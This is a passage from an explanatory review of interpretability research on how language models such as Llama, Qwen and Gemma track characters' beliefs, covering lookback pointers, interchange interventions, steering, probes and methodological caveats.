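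Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Nobody changes what is in a container after filling it, so a character is either right about the contents or has no belief about them. The stories test whether a model keeps track of who knows what, which is only part of what the Sally–Anne task requires. (Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, study sentences in which belief and reality do differ.)

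### A hypothesis with named parts

Prakash and colleagues wrote down the computation they thought Llama was performing as a causal model, a short program with named variables that a researcher can change one at a time. For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, it works as follows:

1. It gives everything an ordering ID, a number that shows whether it came first or second among things of its kind. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2. The bottle and the cup are containers 1 and 2, and beer and coffee are drinks 1 and 2.
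2. It stores the address (character 1, container 1) at the word "beer", along with the payload "drink 1". At "coffee" it stores the address (character 2, container 2) and the payload "drink 2".
3. It turns the question about Carla and the cup into the pointer (character 2, container 2).
4. In the binding lookback, it matches this pointer to the address at "coffee" and fetches the payload, "drink 2".
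5. In the answer lookback, it uses "drink 2" as a new pointer. This matches the number of the word "coffee", and the program fetches the word itself.

So in step 4 the model fetches another pointer, an arrangement that programmers call a double pointer. A question about Carla and the bottle would produce the pointer (character 2, container 1), which matches neither address. The right answer is then "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no step that produces it.

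This program gets the right answers, but so would many others. What makes the hypothesis testable is that it also predicts what should happen when something goes wrong inside. Researchers make the same change in the program and in Llama, and compare the answers. The approach is called causal abstraction, and its measure is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = pairs on which Llama's answer after the swap matches the program's / all pairs tested

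Suppose the program predicts how a swap will change Llama's answer in each of 80 pairs of stories, for example from "coffee" to "beer". If Llama gives the predicted answer in 76 pairs, its original answer in three and some other answer in one, the IIA is 76/80, or 95%. In most of these experiments the predicted answer differs from the original one, so a swap that did nothing would score 0%.

Prakash and colleagues carried out each swap at one layer after another. The layers where the IIA is high show where Llama holds the information in question.

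### Finding Carla's drink by number

To locate the addresses and payloads, Prakash and colleagues paired the story with one that reports the same two events in the opposite order. Carla fills the cup with coffee, and then Bob fills the bottle with beer. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama answers "coffee" for both stories. The researchers then replaced Llama's activity at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with its activity at the same words in the paired story.

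Each drink received activity from the same word, so the answer would stay "coffee" if that activity encoded only the word. But beer comes second in the paired story, so its activity there should also include the address (character 2, container 2). Carla and her cup still come second in the original, so the question still produces the matching pointer, which should now lead to beer. Llama did answer "beer", most consistently when the researchers made the swap between layers 33 and 38. Swaps at early layers did not have this effect, presumably because the ordering IDs had not yet reached the drinks.

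The causal model does not fully explain why the effect faded after layer 38. The swap also exchanges the drinks' own numbers, which the answer lookback later uses, so the swap should keep redirecting the answer until that lookback, somewhere after layer 52. Perhaps Llama copies the drinks' numbers to other tokens before the lookback.

Another pair of swaps tested where the addresses and pointers come from. According to the causal model, Llama first attaches the ordering IDs to the names and containers in the story, then copies them to both the drinks and the question. In the new paired story, Carla again acts first, but this time she fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Prakash and colleagues inserted the activity from this story's names and containers into the original story, which should make Carla character 1 and her cup container 1.

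If Llama copies these numbers to both places, the swap alone should change nothing, because the pointer and the address change together and still match. The researchers therefore repeated the swap while freezing the activity at "beer" and "coffee", which kept the old addresses in place. The question then produces the pointer (character 1, container 1), which is the old address of "beer". As predicted, Llama answered "beer" in this version for swaps between layers 20 and 34, whereas without freezing, the swap seldom changed the answer. This is good evidence that the same information goes to two places, which distinguishes a lookback from passing the information along.

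The pointer first forms at the character's name and the container in the question, and then moves to the last token. Prakash and colleagues could alter its two parts separately. In one test, they asked about a character and a container that did not belong together, so the right answer was "unknown". When they changed only the number at the character's name in the question, Llama named the drink in that container instead. The name and the container therefore contribute separately, as the causal model requires.

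### An answer that neither story gives

The clearest evidence concerns the answer lookback. The original and paired stories are the same as in the last experiment:

- In the original, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. Carla believes the cup contains coffee.
- In the paired story, Carla fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Carla believes the cup contains tea.

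This time Prakash and colleagues replaced the activity at only one token, the colon after "Answer", which is the last token before Llama's reply. The result depended on the layer, and the IIA was close to 100% at both stages.

| Layers of the swap | Llama's answer | What the inserted activity seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | the answer is the first of the two drinks |
| 56 onwards | tea | the answer is tea |

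"Tea" is unsurprising because Llama has retrieved the answer to the paired story by layer 56, and the swap carries that answer over. "Beer" is the wrong answer to the original story, and the word cannot have come from the inserted activity because the paired story doesn't mention beer. The inserted activity must instead carry something that picks out tea in one story and beer in the other, and each is the first drink mentioned in its story.

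Other explanations predict different answers. If the inserted activity had carried the word "tea", Llama would have answered "tea" at these layers too. If it had carried Carla's name, Llama would have answered "coffee", her drink in the original story. A swap with no effect would also have left "coffee". A swap that only disrupted the computation might sometimes have produced "beer", the only other drink in the story, but it would hardly have done so nearly every time. The causal model predicts "beer" because it treats position and content as separate variables, and Llama's answers could easily have contradicted that prediction.

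Other accounts of what the pointer encodes are still possible. With only two drinks, a pointer meaning "the first drink" has the same effect as one meaning "not the second". Because the first character always uses the first container and the first drink, the activity could also be pointing to the first event as a whole.

Prakash and colleagues also asked how much of the activity was needed. Instead of replacing all 8,192 numbers, they replaced only the part that lies along certain directions:

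new activity = P × paired activity + (1 − P) × original activity

Here P is a projection that keeps only the chosen directions, and 1 − P keeps the rest. For example, suppose activity consisted of two numbers, (3, 5) in the original story and (7, 1) in the paired story. If P kept only the first number, the new activity would be (7, 5). For the pointer, 20 directions were enough to produce "beer", and for the payload, 33 were enough to produce "tea".

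The researchers found these directions by training a selection procedure to produce the predicted answer on 80 pairs of stories. Because such a procedure can find directions that work only on its training stories, they checked the result on another 80 pairs. They also looked at the model's parameters, which do not depend on any swap. In later layers, the parts of attention that compute queries read strongly from the directions that hold the pointer, as expected if those layers use the pointer for matching.

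### When one character can see the other

If a story doesn't mention who can see whom, Llama only has to track who filled what. Once visibility is described, Carla may also know about a drink she did not pour. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a further step, the visibility lookback. It forms a "visibility ID" at the sentence that describes who can observe whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to later tokens as a pointer. The model matches the two to bring information about the observed character to the question.

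In one example, Carla fills a cup with beer, and Bob then fills a bottle with coffee. Neither can see the other, so Llama answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. In the paired story, the drinks are tea and water, and Carla can see Bob, so the answer is "water". If a swap transfers only the fact that Carla can see Bob from the paired story to the first, Llama should answer "coffee", which is not the answer to either story.

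| Where the researchers swapped activity | Layers at which Llama gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the tokens after it | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 on, including 24 to 31 |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works alone, but the two together do. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the address and the pointer. Swapping the visibility sentences changes only the address, and swapping the question changes only the pointer, so both swaps are needed to keep them matched.

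A simpler explanation also fits the results. The information about visibility may move gradually from the sentence to the question between layers 24 and 31. Each place would then hold part of it for a while, and only swapping both would transfer all of it. This experiment had no step like freezing the drinks, which separated the address from the pointer in the binding lookback. The evidence for a lookback is therefore weaker here, although there is strong evidence that Llama uses the visibility sentences.

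Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what the payload means, but they suspect that it is the ordering ID of the observed character. They base this on an experiment in which they blocked the second visibility sentence's attention to the first visibility sentence, to the part of the story about the observed character, or to both, and then restored attention one layer at a time. Each block lowered the IIA.

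Some of this drop may occur because the visibility sentence names both characters, and the model may still be retrieving their ordering IDs there until about layer 15. But the IIA stayed low at later layers too, especially with both sentences blocked, so the visibility sentence evidently depends on other information from the earlier text. Bob's ordering ID is a reasonable guess, but information about what Bob did would explain the drop just as well.

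This gap matters because the visibility lookback is the step most closely tied to belief. In this step, a model would have to combine what one character did with what another could see. The evidence is better for the binding and answer lookbacks, but they would be just as useful for tasks that don't involve belief, such as remembering who ordered which drink.

### Other stories and other models

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, which is enough to establish effects this large. If a swap worked on all 80, the true rate would very probably be above 96%. The lack of variety is a more serious limit. All the stories follow the same few templates, with two characters who each fill one container, and the prompt states the rules for who knows what. In the transparent-container tests by Pi and colleagues, GPT-4 had trouble mainly with working out what a character learns from what she sees,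 and CausalToM leaves out most of that difficulty.

Prakash and colleagues also discarded stories that Llama had answered incorrectly. There were few of these, so discarding them hardly biases the sample. However, the results describe how the model succeeds and do not show whether its mistakes come from a faulty lookback or something else.

BigToM provides a partial check, because its stories are more varied and include false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues could not repeat every experiment on it, and they call the results preliminary. In one pair of stories, the answer to the original was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities in that story. The other story, on a different subject, had the answer "thrilling plot", the first of its two. After a swap at the last token, Llama answered the original with "oat milk", the first possibility. The layers involved were also similar to those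 for CausalToM.

| What the swap changed | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the answer, at the last token | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| The answer itself, at the last token | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility, at the sentence describing it | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| Visibility, at the question | after 31 | after 26 |

The researchers paired false-belief stories with true-belief ones for the visibility swaps in BigToM. Transferring information about what the character had noticed between the paired stories made Llama switch to the other answer, which was now incorrect. This is the only part of the study that deals directly with false beliefs, and it suggests that Llama uses the same kind of process for them.

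However, tests on BigToM cannot distinguish a pointer to "the first state mentioned" from a pointer to "the state before the change". The stories describe the initial state and then the change, so the first possibility is normally also what the character originally believed, and both pointers would lead to the same answer.

Prakash and colleagues also found that the directions that encode the pointer in BigToM differ considerably from those in CausalToM, although Llama seems to go through similar steps on both datasets. There is thus no sign of a single set of directions that always encodes what a character believes, and a monitor built to read beliefs from the CausalToM directions would probably fail on BigToM.

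They then repeated the CausalToM swaps on two more open-weight models, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, made by Alibaba. Both showed the same pattern, again with 80 pairs per experiment. The researchers lacked the computing resources to look for the relevant directions in these models, so they replaced the whole list of numbers at each token. The Qwen result is more informative, since two Llama models might share a mechanism because Meta trained them in similar ways.

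Finally, they tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models they tested could answer the questions when the story did not mention visibility, but none could do so consistently when it did, even though the prompt still gave the rules and the same models had handled two characters almost perfectly. The researchers ran the swaps only on Qwen and only on stories without visibility, and found the same binding and answer lookbacks. This helps with the earlier doubt about the pointer, because with three drinks "not the second" would no longer identify a single answer.

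### When there are more than two or three events

Numbering items by position works well for short stories, but *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that it becomes unreliable in longer ones. Its experiments use the same kind of swap as the lookback study, which Geiger also worked on, but on plain facts with no mention of beliefs.

In the original text of their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the paired text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers inserted activity from the last token of the paired text into the original, at a layer just before the model fetches the answer. The new answer shows what kind of pointer the activity contained.

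| Mechanism | What the pointer refers to | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

The positional mechanism corresponds to ordering IDs. The reflexive mechanism is easy to confuse with having already fetched the answer, since both would produce "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the paired answer to "cod", which does not appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at this layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. So the model held only a pointer at the earlier layer, and that pointer had nothing to match in the original text.

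With 20 pairs in the list, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer for the first and last pairs, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers for pairs in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the right position, as if the pointer gave only an approximate position. The decline in the middle grew steadily as the list went from 3 pairs to 20.

The other two mechanisms make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula that gives each item i a score:

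score(i) = w₁ × (bell curve centred on the position) + w₂ × (1 if i goes with the name) + w₃ × (1 if i is the word pointed to)

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle, and the weights are fitted to the model's behaviour. The researchers compared the formula's predictions with a small Gemma model's probabilities after the swaps, using a measure on which 1 means identical. The formula scored about 0.95. An account based on exact position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. The general pattern, with position strongest at the ends, appeared in all nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

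These findings are consistent with those of Prakash and colleagues. In the swap that turned "coffee" into "beer", a lexical pointer to Carla would have produced "coffee", so Llama was relying on position. But in a story with only two events, one is first and the other is last, which is where position works best. The near-perfect scores on CausalToM are therefore weak evidence of how well position works in a story with 20 events, let alone the 100 in a StorySim story.

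The length of the text matters as well as the number of items. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the pairs, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. Positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. If models retrieve facts about characters' beliefs in the same way, they may sometimes retrieve what a neighbouring character saw or did when the story is long. On a benchmark, this would look like a failure to understand beliefs, even though the model had only mixed up two events.

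## Is the mechanism specific to beliefs, and have other teams found it?

The lookback study leaves open whether models handle questions about beliefs differently from other questions. Steele and colleagues (July 2026) investigated this by comparing what a character believes with what is true, and Sahin and colleagues (November 2026) by comparing beliefs with photographs and computer code. Both found mechanisms that models use for more than beliefs.

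### Why researchers compare beliefs with photographs

The photograph task makes much the same demands as the Sally–Anne task but doesn't involve a belief. If someone photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue and the owner then drives it to Juniper Lane, a reader asked where the truck is in the photograph has to remember the old location, notice that the truck has moved, and still answer with the old location. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) similarly asks what an old printed bus schedule shows after the departure time has changed.

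This makes the false photograph a good control. If part of a brain responds to false beliefs but not to false photographs, memory and the oddity of an outdated answer can't explain the difference. In brain-imaging studies, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. According to Sahin and colleagues, researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds, although some question that interpretation.

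In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for an equivalent in 11 language models. They used ten stories of each kind to find the 1% of units most active for beliefs, set those units to zero, and tested the models on ToMi, FANToM and a third benchmark. This did not worsen the models' performance significantly more than removing random units did. Removing units selected with arithmetic problems worsened the models' answers about beliefs more than removing the supposed belief units did.

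This result is only weak evidence that models have no specialised units, because the method may be bad at finding them. For example, on a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units reduced performance more than removing the most active ones.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues started from a model's behavior and looked for the parts responsible. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in the lookback study, and repeated some of the work on Google's Gemma-2-27B-it. Their belief stories are about a food truck that moves, a friend who dyes her hair, and a library book that a librarian reshelves. Each story has a version in which the character learns of the change and a version with a photograph.

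The third kind of prompt is a few lines of Python. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, whereas `b = a` only gives the same list another name. If the program then changes an item in `a`, `b` still holds the old item in the first case but has the new one in the second. The prompt has no characters, but the copy is like a character who missed the change.

Each layer of a model divides attention among several heads, which do their matching separately. Qwen has 1,920 heads. Sahin and colleagues took one head's output at the last token of a source prompt, put it in the same place in a target prompt, and measured how the answer changed. They built pairs of prompts that differed in whether the belief was out of date ("divergence"), in the correct answer, or in both. The correct answers are in brackets.

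| What differs | Source story | Target story | Answer if the head carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Truck goes from Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck goes from Juniper to Elm, Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
| Answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (Juniper) | Elm |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

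The divergence pairs are the most informative. The answer to both stories is "Elm", so a head that carried only the answer would change nothing. A head that carried the fact that Alice missed the move should push the target towards "Juniper", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

The causal mediation score measures that push:

s = (f(p\*)[y′] − f(p\*)[y]) − (f(p)[y′] − f(p)[y])

Here p is the target prompt, p\* is the same prompt with the head's output replaced, y is the correct answer and y′ is the answer predicted after the swap. f gives an answer's logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability. The difference between two logits equals the log odds, so s is the change in log odds. If Juniper's logit is 6 below Elm's before the swap and 3 below it afterward, the head scores 3. The model would still answer "Elm", so a head can score well without changing any answers.

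In Qwen, the heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and the heads that responded to the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly across heads (0.21). When the stories differed in both divergence and answer, the sum of a head's two separate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with its new score, compared with 0.81 for the divergence score alone and 0.72 for the answer score alone. In Gemma, the sum's correlation was 0.99. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers detect whether a representation is out of date and that later heads use this to retrieve the answer.

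The divergence scores for beliefs also correlated with those for code (0.87) and photographs (0.76). Python commands and a story about a food truck have little in common on the surface, so the result for code is strong evidence that Qwen did not simply memorise how false-belief stories go.

However, the outdated location is always mentioned first in these stories, so a head that signaled "use the first place" would look the same as one that signaled "Alice's belief is out of date". Sahin and colleagues therefore used filler text to vary positions in the code prompts. The activity of the divergence heads for code correlated much more strongly with the distinction between a copy and another name (rank correlation of 0.85) than with any measure of the queried item's position (0.21 at most). Swaps also worked about as well when the answer was at the same position in both prompts.

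These controls do not rule out every alternative. When a copy differs from the original, the copy always holds the older value, so the signal might mean "use the older value". A test could separate the two readings by keeping the truck on Elm Avenue while someone wrongly tells Alice that it has moved to Juniper Lane. Her belief would then be false but would hold the newer value.

### Steering a belief with a photograph

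Similar scores could arise from heads that are active in all three tasks but do different things in each. Sahin and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt. One common way to find a direction is to average the activity over two sets of prompts and subtract:

new activity = old activity + α × (average for set A − average for set B)

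If the averages are (2, 5) for true beliefs and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction is (1, 4). Adding it to a false-belief story should make the model treat the belief as true, and a negative α should do the opposite.

The researchers steered 22 divergence heads with directions from each of the three tasks. On belief questions, directions from the belief task shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions of the same length did, compared with 23.2 for the photograph task and 15.6 for the code task. A shift of 23.2 logits multiplies the odds by about 12 billion. Shuffling the directions among the heads almost eliminated the effect, so each head needed its own direction.

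The photograph result is even more striking because the researchers tested the belief directions on the same prompts they had used to estimate them, which should have favoured those directions. But transfer was much weaker in some other combinations. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect from the task's own directions.

| Questions steered | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
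|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

If the three tasks relied only on one common signal, the numbers should be more even. The researchers chose the 22 heads for their effect on belief questions, which may explain part of the unevenness. The heads evidently carry a signal common to all three tasks, but the code prompts in particular seem to rely on other signals as well.

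A large shift in logits also may not change a model's answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues steered the whole residual stream just before the later heads. On false-belief stories, this moved the answer by 13.5 logits, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%. On true-belief stories, a shift of 5.4 logits cut accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random direction cut it to 85.8%. The same steering also lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on simple questions about where something was, which didn't involve beliefs. So the direction did not selectively control beliefs, or outdated representations in general.

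The later heads normally attend more to the correct location than to the other one, but steering in this experiment reversed that pattern. Restoring these heads' original queries while keeping the steering undid 21% of the shift on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories. The signal therefore seems to work partly as a pointer, directing the later heads' attention to a location, and partly by some route that the study does not identify.

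### A value slot and a router

Steele and colleagues used much simpler texts, such as one in which Anna believes the cup is blue when it is red. The model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The two facts come in random order, so a rule such as "use the first colour" fails, though it would work in the food-truck stories.

Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model separates belief from reality. This method trains a small set of directions so that swapping activity along them changes the answer as intended. Directions found at the colour word could change what the model said Anna believed. The same directions changed its answers about reality 89% to 95% as effectively in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Transfer from reality to belief was slightly lower in OLMo-2, at 85%. Steele and colleagues call this a value slot, which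 holds a colour but does not determine whether the colour belongs to Anna's belief or to the real cup.

The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. Suppose Anna believes a red cup is blue, and the question is "The cup is", which the models usually complete with "red". The researchers copied in part of the models' activity from another text, in which someone believes that a different object is green. The answer should become "green" if that activity carried a colour, and "blue" if it carried an instruction to consult the belief. The models answered "blue" every time.

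A matching experiment turned belief questions into reality questions. The directions for the two experiments were nearly unrelated, and using either set in the other experiment recovered at most 28% of the effect. So the models seem to have separate signals for what Anna thinks and what is true.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same team extended the comparison to paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. Directions trained to select one kind of alternative to reality also worked on the others. On a scale where 0 is no better than random directions and 1 is as good as on the kind they were trained on, transfer was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical situations than from the other kinds. The transfer fits the photograph result, although the painting texts only state what a painting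 shows and do not involve an outdated picture.

These three models have only about 3 billion parameters, and the team's own belief study suggests that models of that size are unreliable on such questions. In one test, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna paint. When asked what color Carol thinks the cup is, Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last. Two other models of about that size also failed, while three models with 7 billion parameters succeeded regardless of the order.

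Steele and colleagues describe this as a change between 3 and 7 billion parameters across five model families. Qwen is the only family they tested at both sizes, so the other comparisons mix size with differences between developers. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% on this test whatever the order, so part of the apparent change came from the smaller model not showing an ability it already had. When the text gave both the belief and the reality, the examples did not help the smaller model keep them apart. It learned a rule based on word order instead, while the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 95%.

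Similar caution applies to questions about second-order beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9% of these questions correctly, and the instruction-tuned version answered 94%. But the base version reached about 100% when the prompt led it through two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks he believes.

### Does a shared mechanism still track beliefs?

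If the model uses the same attention heads to answer questions about Alice's belief and about a photograph, it can answer correctly without any concept of a mind. Neuroscientists would draw the same conclusion, since the photograph control is meant to subtract whatever the two tasks have in common. Sahin and colleagues are more cautious. They find no mechanism that serves only beliefs, but they allow that one may exist elsewhere in the model.

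On the other hand, the definition of belief tracking doesn't require a mechanism used only for beliefs. A calculator adds prices with the same circuits it uses to add weights, but it is still adding prices. If Qwen uses a general mechanism to keep the truck's real location separate from the outdated one Alice believes, and uses the right one to answer each question, it is tracking her belief.

The swaps may also miss a difference between the tasks. To tell whether a photograph is out of date, a reader only needs to know when someone took it, but to tell whether Alice's belief is out of date, the reader has to work out what she saw or what somebody told her. Sahin and colleagues replace the heads' outputs at the last token, and the model may already have worked this out by then. The two tasks could therefore share the heads that receive the result even if they don't share the steps that produce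 it.

Steele and colleagues show that this inference affects the answer. When they changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Adding a similar sentence to a text that stated a belief outright had no effect. They have not found where in the model the inference takes place, so the part of the task most like reasoning about minds remains the least understood. GPT-4 also had trouble with this inference when the containers were transparent.

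Another open question is whether the mechanism distinguishes one character's belief from another's. Suppose Alice leaves while the truck is on Elm Avenue, Bob leaves after it has moved to Juniper Lane, and it then moves again. Both beliefs are out of date, but they differ. The model could not use a signal that means only "out of date" to choose the right location for each character. The ordering IDs in the lookback account could distinguish the two beliefs, because they include the character. Sahin and colleagues name this kind of story as an important next test.

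*Mechanist* (2026) reports that an AI system for studying neural networks found "belief heads" in two Pythia models and again in OLMo. The test used questions about facts, personal beliefs and attributed beliefs. This comparison can show that a head distinguishes beliefs from facts, but not that it is specific to beliefs, because none of the questions concern another kind of representation, such as a photograph.

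Claims that an attention head serves one particular task need care. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed heads from GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, while it copied word sequences. The five most important heads clearly mattered for copying on new examples. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

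The evidence so far counts against a specialised belief mechanism in the stages these studies examined, but it does not show that the models fail to track beliefs. It also makes passing a false-belief test weaker evidence of theory of mind, since the ability to handle outdated records would be enough to pass.

### How the results fit the lookback account

Both teams build on the work of Prakash and colleagues, and each proposes that its own signal works together with a lookback.

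| | Prakash and colleagues | Sahin and colleagues | Steele and colleagues (belief study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-70B; main swaps repeated on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B; some tests on Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B |
| Stories | Two characters each fill a container | Something changes, and a character, photograph or copied list may be out of date | One object has a believed colour and a real colour |
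| Method | Swapping activity at chosen tokens and layers | Swapping the outputs of single heads; steering | Swapping activity along trained directions |
| What agrees | A pointer reaches the end of the prompt before the answer does | A signal that is not itself the answer redirects later heads | A signal selects belief or reality without carrying a colour |
| What is untested | Photographs and code | Ordering IDs; two characters with different beliefs | Ordering IDs; whether the router works by matching queries to keys |

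The three accounts agree only in general terms that the model stores information early and later uses a separate signal to select what to retrieve. The studies used different models, stories and methods, so this agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of one dataset.

The more specific claims have less support. Neither newer study tests the central claim of the lookback account, that a model numbers characters and containers in order. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects either the old or the current value, which a lookback then fetches. But each story has only two locations, so they cannot distinguish a pointer from a simple push towards one location.

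Steele and colleagues rely on Prakash and colleagues for the claim that a model uses the lookback to infer a character's belief from what the character saw, and do not test it. Their second paper describes the lookback and the router as two stages of one mechanism. The belief study is more cautious and says that a further experiment, on how queries match keys, is needed before the router can be identified as part of a lookback.

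Nobody appears to have published a dedicated reproduction of the lookback study. The newer studies use different stories to address different questions. A useful replication would not be hard to design, because two of the teams have already worked with the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Researchers could apply Prakash and colleagues' swaps to the photograph stories, or the head-by-head test to the two-character stories. If the divergence heads and the lookback are parts of one process, blocking the heads should interfere with the lookback.

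### Could a search find this mechanism in any network?

Distributed alignment search searches a network's activity for directions that fit a hypothesis. Such a search can go wrong if the alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the variables of a proposed program, is allowed to be too complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, any network can be matched to any program under fairly mild assumptions.

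They also did this in practice with untrained language models, whose parameters were random. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. With a flexible enough map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though the models could not do the task.

This is possible because even a random network produces different activity for different inputs. A sufficiently flexible map can learn which activity should count as which value, like a lookup table, so the map itself performs the computation attributed to the network. The proof does not apply to linear maps, which can only rotate and stretch the activity. Prakash and colleagues and Steele and colleagues both search only linear directions.

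Much of the evidence does not depend on a search. Prakash and colleagues obtained the answer "beer" by replacing all the activity at a token, and searched only to find out how much of that activity was necessary. Sahin and colleagues replaced the complete outputs of heads and took their steering directions from simple averages. They chose which heads to steer, which is a different source of error, and they checked the scores against random reassignments of the heads.

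Where a search does matter, random directions provide a baseline. In the second study by Steele and colleagues, swapping activity along one random direction produced the intended answer 58% of the time in Qwen2.5-3B, so a score of 58% on this test is not evidence of partial success. Using one trained direction raised the rate to 88%, and using four raised it to 100%. A steering direction computed from simple averages, as in the formula above, did no better than random ones on these texts.

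A stricter control removes the directions and leaves everything else alone. This should have little effect if the directions can steer the model but it doesn't normally use them. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions, or the router from the other position, changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though it had answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before any removal. This control is the best answer to the objection because it tests what the model uses when nothing has been inserted.

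Even a perfect interchange score is incomplete evidence, because it compares final answers and usually does not test the parts of the network that the hypothesis ignores. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over thirty ways of scoring explanations on ten systems whose workings were known. The only measures that reliably distinguished good explanations from broken ones were those that intervened on the system, including the parts that the explanation left out. For the belief studies, that would mean disturbing everything outside the proposed lookback or router and checking that the answers stay the same.

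Average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network that seemed to hold the result, with an accuracy of 78%. That place matched the result well as long as "A and B" was false, when the result depends only on C. Nobody seems to have applied this method to beliefs yet. It could show, for example, whether a lookback explains answers about characters who missed an event but not about characters who heard about it from someone else.

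### Reading beliefs with probes

An older method looks for beliefs in a model's activity without changing anything. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on that activity. To predict whether a character thinks an object is in the box, it computes

P(box) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

where x is the activity and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. If x is (2, 1), w is (1, −1) and b is 0, the probability is 73%.

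Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained such probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes could decode both the character's belief and the real state of the world, in Mistral and in a DeepSeek model of the same size. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their performance on theory-of-mind questions. This was early evidence that a model's activity distinguishes the two perspectives and that the difference can affect its answers.

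A probe can succeed without detecting beliefs. If the believed location always comes first in a story, the probe may only be reading word order. It may also be flexible enough to learn almost any labels, which researchers can check with control tasks, such as training it on arbitrary labels. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used control tasks on models of different sizes and found that the belief representations were not just by-products of chance correlations. The representations were better in larger and fine-tuned models, but changes to the prompt disturbed them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the representation of the real state of the world was more stable. Editing the models' internal activity could correct some wrong answers, so the models could use at least part of what the probes found.

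The study by Steele and colleagues shows why a successful probe is not enough. At the colour word, a probe identified with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about the belief or the sentence about reality. Yet the directions that controlled the answer at that word worked almost equally well for both. From the probe alone, one might conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word, but the swaps suggest that it does so at the end of the question.

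### CoSToM

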